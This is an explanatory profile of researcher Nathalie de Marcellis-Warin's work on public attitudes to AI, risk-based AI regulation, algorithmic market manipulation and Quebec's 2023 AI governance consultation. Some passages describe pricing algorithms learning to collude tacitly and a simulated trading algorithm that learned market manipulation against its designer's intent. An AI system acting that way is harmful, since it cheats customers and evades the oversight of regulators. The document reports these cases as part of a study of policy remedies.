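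People started using generative AI despite their fears. In the previous edition, Université Laval (2025) found that 89% of people who knew or used generative AI had at least one fear about it, most often fake news (51%), the erosion of critical thinking (49%) and the security of personal data (49%). This fits her model, in which people put up with a risk when they see enough benefit. It also shows that trust only partly explains adoption, because someone who wants help with a letter can try a chatbot without any confidence in the government. Trust in public institutions matters more when a school or ministry makes the choice for people.

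A government that responds to concerns about AI only with privacy policies will miss many of them. Among internet users who had heard of generative AI but never used it, Université Laval (2026) found that 52% preferred dealing with humans, 52% saw no need for it, and 41% didn't want to share personal information. Better data protection wouldn't change the first two reasons, or ease the parents' worry about contact between teachers and pupils.

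### Informing the decision, or winning consent?

A critic could object that research like this helps governments sell decisions they have already made. Much in the parents' study could support that objection. The ministry that might introduce the tools commissioned the study, and ministry staff helped check the questionnaire. The introduction presents parents' understanding and trust as essential "to avoid any resistance", and the section on parents who trust nobody recommends stronger communication to overcome their resistance. In the two scenarios, parents read about benefits and safeguards but not the case against the tools.

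The wider use of surveys also has critics. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers use surveys to answer calls for public engagement in AI, drawing on a pilot survey in six countries and a review of 44 papers. The Quebec study shows the basic difficulty. A parent could approve or reject a tutoring app, but couldn't use that question to say the school should spend the money on a human tutor instead.

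Social acceptability, as she and Mondin use the term, allows a community to say no. They accept that the committed opponents may be legitimately cautious, and they want parents' concerns to shape how schools govern AI. Parents' organisations also contributed to the questionnaire. The Barometer regularly reports public opposition, such as the 67% of Quebecers who opposed eating genetically modified food in 2025, and its stated purpose is to help bring policy closer to what the public thinks.

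I think this reply works better for the Barometer than for the parents' study. The study treats refusal mostly as something to overcome and doesn't specify how much opposition, or what kind, should make the ministry change or drop a tool. Without that, "taking concerns into account" commits the ministry to very little. Her advice would be stronger if it called for the ministry to consult parents before choosing any software, ask which uses they would refuse, and publish what it changed as a result.

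## What regulation has she supported, and what have governments done with the advice?

De Marcellis-Warin supports regulating AI according to risk, with checks before companies put a risky system into use and liability if it later causes harm. The Quebec Innovation Council gave the provincial government similar advice in January 2024, after a consultation in which she co-led one group, but she did not write the advice. The statement of principles that Quebec published in 2025 covers far less than the law the Council wanted.

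### Matching the rules to the risk

Her most recent signed work on regulation is about the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and transparency rules for certain others. In *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques. Perspectives économiques et éthiques*, de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin (2025) discussed whether the European approach is adequate for advanced AI, including generative AI and "conscious AI", which nobody has yet shown to exist.

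They consider the precautionary principle crucial for preventing catastrophes. Economists apply this principle to harms that could be severe or irreversible and whose probability nobody can estimate well. Waiting for better evidence makes sense when a mistake is easy to correct. Otherwise, the evidence may arrive together with the damage, so some early protection can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. But people also go without the benefits of any useful system that a regulator delays.

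The three researchers also argue that regulation should stay flexible and combine rules that apply before harm occurs with rules that apply after it. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The law could require the supplier to test the software on past cases, and still make the supplier liable if the software later missed a heart attack. Liability would cover failures that the tests missed. Testing is most useful against harm that money can't repair, or that would bankrupt the company before it had paid its victims.

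This framework sets requirements in proportion to the risk of each application, according to CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025). A shop's chatbot would therefore face lighter rules than the hospital's software.

But the shop and the hospital may be using the same language model. If legal duties apply only to applications, they will fall mainly on the businesses that build or use those applications, although the model's developer probably knows most about what the model can do. Anyone worried about catastrophic risks has a reason to regulate the developers of the most powerful models too, whatever customers use those models for. The AI Act does this through separate obligations for general-purpose models.

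### Checking algorithms before they do harm

She had already made a more detailed case for advance checks in a working paper about companies that mislead or overcharge their customers. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* (de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and colleagues, 2020) opens with two American cases, one involving the video-call company Zoom. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Zoom of advertising stronger encryption than it provided. Zoom also promised to encrypt recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but could take up to 60 days.

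In November 2020, Zoom agreed in a settlement to improve its security. By then it had grown from 10 million daily users in 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. The settlement could change Zoom's future conduct, but it couldn't give honest competitors the customers they might have won. De Marcellis-Warin and her co-authors concluded that penalties after the fact may come too late to prevent irreversible damage and may not deter companies.

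They expected AI to make the problem worse. It can narrow the choices customers see, or find the moment when a particular person is easiest to pressure. It can also help a seller estimate the most each customer would pay. For example, someone willing to pay $100 for a product with a standard price of $70 gains $30 from the purchase. A seller whose software predicts that limit could charge $99 and keep $29 of that gain.

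Pricing algorithms might also learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to fix them. Each algorithm learns that its rivals respond to its price cuts with their own, so all of them stop cutting. Customers pay as much as they would under a cartel, but investigators have no secret meeting or message to find, so intent is hard to prove.

To counter collusion by pricing algorithms, de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues suggested that regulators test the algorithms with something like bank stress tests. A regulator would run competing algorithms together, using market data from the companies, and observe how quickly and under what conditions they began to collude. The regulator and the companies could then set limits, such as on how often prices may change.

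Once the algorithms were in use, the regulator would monitor the market for patterns that make no economic sense unless a company is abusing its position. A company whose prices fitted such a pattern would have to show a legitimate reason for them. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the company, which is reasonable when only the company can inspect its algorithm. But justifying its prices could be expensive for a small firm that the software flags by mistake.

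The paper also covers tools for consumers. Non-profit groups could monitor sellers, and individuals could use "counter-algorithms" that detect manipulation or send false signals to confuse a seller's profile of them. The four authors acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the people easiest to manipulate are the least likely to use such tools. Large companies also have far more data and computing power than any shopper. Counter-algorithms therefore seem more like a supplement for confident users than public protection.

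They favour strict liability, under which the party that controls an AI system and profits from it pays for the harm it causes, even without proof of fault. They cite a simulation by Mizuta (2020) in which a trading algorithm learned that manipulating the market was the best strategy, although its designer did not intend this. A victim who had to prove intent or carelessness would probably lose such a case.

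### A trust index with an interested author

The proposal they develop furthest is a trust index. A company would answer weighted questions about its data, security, transparency, algorithms, ethics and legal compliance. It would get a score for each area, which it could compare with a benchmark or the average of other participants, and would publish the results on its website and in its annual report. Investors and customers would reward high scores, so companies would have a reason to improve before any regulator got involved.

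This is the weakest of the proposals. The paper recommends the index to the European Commission, but one of the paper's four authors, Eva Thelisson, works at the AI Transparency Institute, which developed the index. The title page does give her affiliation. The sample scores illustrate how the index works but don't test whether companies with high scores treat their customers better.

Another weakness of the index is that it relies on a company's own answers. A company that misleads its customers about encryption, the behaviour described at the start of the paper, could also give false answers on the index's questionnaire. An independent expert would review the company's documents, which helps, but those could be wrong too. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues leave open whether the index would be enough to give consumers full confidence, and they expect that legislation will probably be indispensable.

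The paper's advice would need some adapting to Canada's division of federal and provincial powers. Competition law is federal, so the Competition Bureau would be the natural body to test pricing algorithms. Quebec could act on manipulative contracts and website designs through its consumer protection law.

Regulators that use AI need supervision too. In *Vers un virage algorithmique de la lutte anticartels ?*, de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin (2022) examined competition authorities' use of algorithms to detect cartels. They were concerned about whether an authority could explain the result, whether bias had affected it, and how the authority would account for its decision. For example, petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may be colluding, or their wholesale costs may have risen at the same time. If the authority can't explain why the software flagged them, the stations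 can't defend themselves properly.

According to Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts*, she and five co-authors also wrote a 2021 report with recommendations for the responsible use of AI in finance.

### The 2023 consultation

The Quebec Innovation Council's consultation was much broader than any of these papers. In April 2023, the government asked the Council for a non-partisan, transparent and inclusive reflection on how to govern AI. *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) reports that the Council brought together nearly 250 experts on six themes and collected more than 420 responses to a public questionnaire. Nearly 1,500 people took part in a public forum. De Marcellis-Warin was one of fifteen people who helped lead the work on the themes.

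These figures show that the Council consulted widely, but they don't measure what Quebecers in general want. People chose whether to answer the questionnaire, and Luc Sirois, who heads the Council, describes the respondents as citizens and experts. Participants in the forum discussed ideas that had emerged from the earlier work, so they had more chance to react to the agenda than to set it.

The final report makes 12 priority recommendations and 25 others. The first is that Quebec start work without delay on a framework law for AI, a general statute that sets principles and leaves much of the detail to regulations. The law would apply to companies and public bodies, and its requirements would depend on the severity of the risk. It would focus on protecting people from systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

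Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give transparency as an example because it had strong support in the consultation. The law could give everyone the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system in a service from a company or public body. Someone who asks about a claim on an insurer's website would then know whether a human or a chatbot was answering.

They argue that a law is needed because existing legislation has gaps and is sometimes hard to apply to AI, and because years of laissez-faire have already caused harm, including disinformation, discrimination and surveillance. They also expect clear rules to help businesses, which need to know what the law requires before they invest. Some participants in the work and employment group had feared that rules would hurt small firms. Both views could be right, since a rule can give a bank useful certainty but cost a ten-person company more than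 it can afford.

The Council's second recommendation is to make an authority independent of the executive responsible for the law. This body would monitor compliance and recommend and draft regulations. It would also run a permanent forum where regulators and the AI sector meet representatives of civil society. The Council's models for the authority include Quebec's financial regulator. Independence would matter because the law would bind the government's own departments, and a ministry introducing AI would be badly placed to police itself.

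The other priorities fall under four goals:

- understanding the changes that AI brings and adapting to them
- training citizens, professionals and workers to use AI responsibly
- continuing research and development, especially on ethical AI
- using the state to support and steer the digital transition.

### Who deserves the credit?

The proposals on regulation come from the Council and its governance group, which de Marcellis-Warin did not lead. The group's file, published by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024), covers a Quebec AI law and a risk-based approach that regulates uses rather than the technology. It makes an exception for generative AI and very capable systems, presumably because they have too many uses to regulate one at a time.

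This is close to the framework in her 2025 article, but the article came out a year after the Council's report, so it can't have been the Council's source. She may have expressed the same ideas in meetings, but a simpler explanation is that the article and the report both drew on a debate already well advanced. The European Commission had proposed its risk-based AI Act in 2021, and Ottawa had introduced a bill aimed at "high-impact" AI systems in 2022.

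She has a stronger claim to the work and employment material. Polytechnique Montréal credits her and Éric Gingras with a 2024 report that has the same title as that group's dossier. That credit makes her more than a neutral chair, but it doesn't show which of the participants' suggestions she would have made herself.

### What Quebec did

The co-leads met Pierre Fitzgibbon in February 2024 to discuss the report. CIRANO lists more than a dozen organisations and universities associated with the co-leads, including the AI institute Mila, the industry group Scale AI and Hydro-Québec, so de Marcellis-Warin was one of many participants. CIRANO's account doesn't mention any commitment by the minister, and Fitzgibbon left politics that September.

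The framework law did not follow quickly. In March 2024, Obvia (2024) wrote that Quebec had no law specifically on AI, only general and specialised rules that partly covered it. After the federal AI bill died in 2025, the law firm Osler's *Trouver le juste équilibre* described AI regulation across Canada as a combination of sector rules and general laws. Its Quebec example was Law 25, a privacy statute, so Quebec apparently still had no AI law of its own.

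Law 25 provides some of the protection the Council wanted by imposing requirements on organisations that make decisions solely by automated processing of personal information. The requirements apply if a lender's software rejects a loan application without human involvement. But if the software recommends a refusal and an employee approves it, the decision is no longer fully automated. A chatbot that only answers questions may not make any decision at all. The right that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy describe would cover the chatbot, because it depends on whether a person is interacting with AI, regardless of who makes the decision.

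Quebec has gone further for its own administration. Its digital ministry, the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, published an edition of its principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies, *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). A directorate responsible for the ethical use of AI and data drafted it, so by 2025 the ministry had officials working specifically on the subject.

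The statement fits the Council's call for principles, but it applies to only part of what the law would have covered. It doesn't apply to a private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants, or to a bank that uses it to assess borrowers. It also doesn't provide the independent supervision that the Council recommended, since the directorate that wrote it belongs to a ministry. The government may have acted on the consultation, but it had a strategy for AI in public administration two years before the consultation began, and could have adopted principles anyway.

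The Council's goal for training is close to what de Marcellis-Warin had advocated in 2022. Nearly two years after the Council reported, Obvia's researchers found almost no training in AI among the union members they surveyed. This suggests that any government action hadn't yet reached many workplaces, but it doesn't prove that the government did nothing, since employers share responsibility for training.

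The education ministry commissioned her study of what parents think about AI in schools, which is good evidence that she has access to the government. Showing that she influenced the ministry would require evidence that it chose different software, or introduced it differently, because of what the parents said.

### Reactions to the Council's report

Obvia supported the idea of a framework law in its March 2024 publication. It quoted the Council's argument that a Quebec law would give private companies legal certainty and set the main directions for governance in each sector. It credited the argument to the Council, not to de Marcellis-Warin. Obvia's support was not independent, since she helped found the network and it was among the organisations associated with the co-leads.

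In the report's foreword, Frantz Saintellemy, then chief executive of the automotive technology company LeddarTech, also called for great vigilance and appropriate regulation. His support as a business executive is notable, but he sat on the Council's board and was endorsing its own report.

The unions and employers who took part in the 2023 workshops spoke before the final recommendations existed. Their comments explain the disagreements the Council had to deal with, such as the one over costs for small firms, but don't show whether these groups supported its final proposals. For example, a union could have welcomed the idea of an AI law and still found the Council's version too weak on workplace surveillance.

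### Ottawa

The federal government proposed a risk-based AI law in Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, three years before de Marcellis-Warin published her article on the subject. The bill died in 2025, which Osler says left Canada without an overall framework for AI across the economy. Her article therefore can't have inspired the bill, and Parliament's failure to pass it was not a rejection of her advice.

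Obvia sent Ottawa its own brief on national AI priorities in October 2025. Polytechnique Montréal doesn't list the brief among de Marcellis-Warin's works, but such lists are often incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that she didn't sign it. If the brief resembles the federal government's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, Obvia may have influenced Ottawa, but the resemblance isn't evidence that de Marcellis-Warin did.
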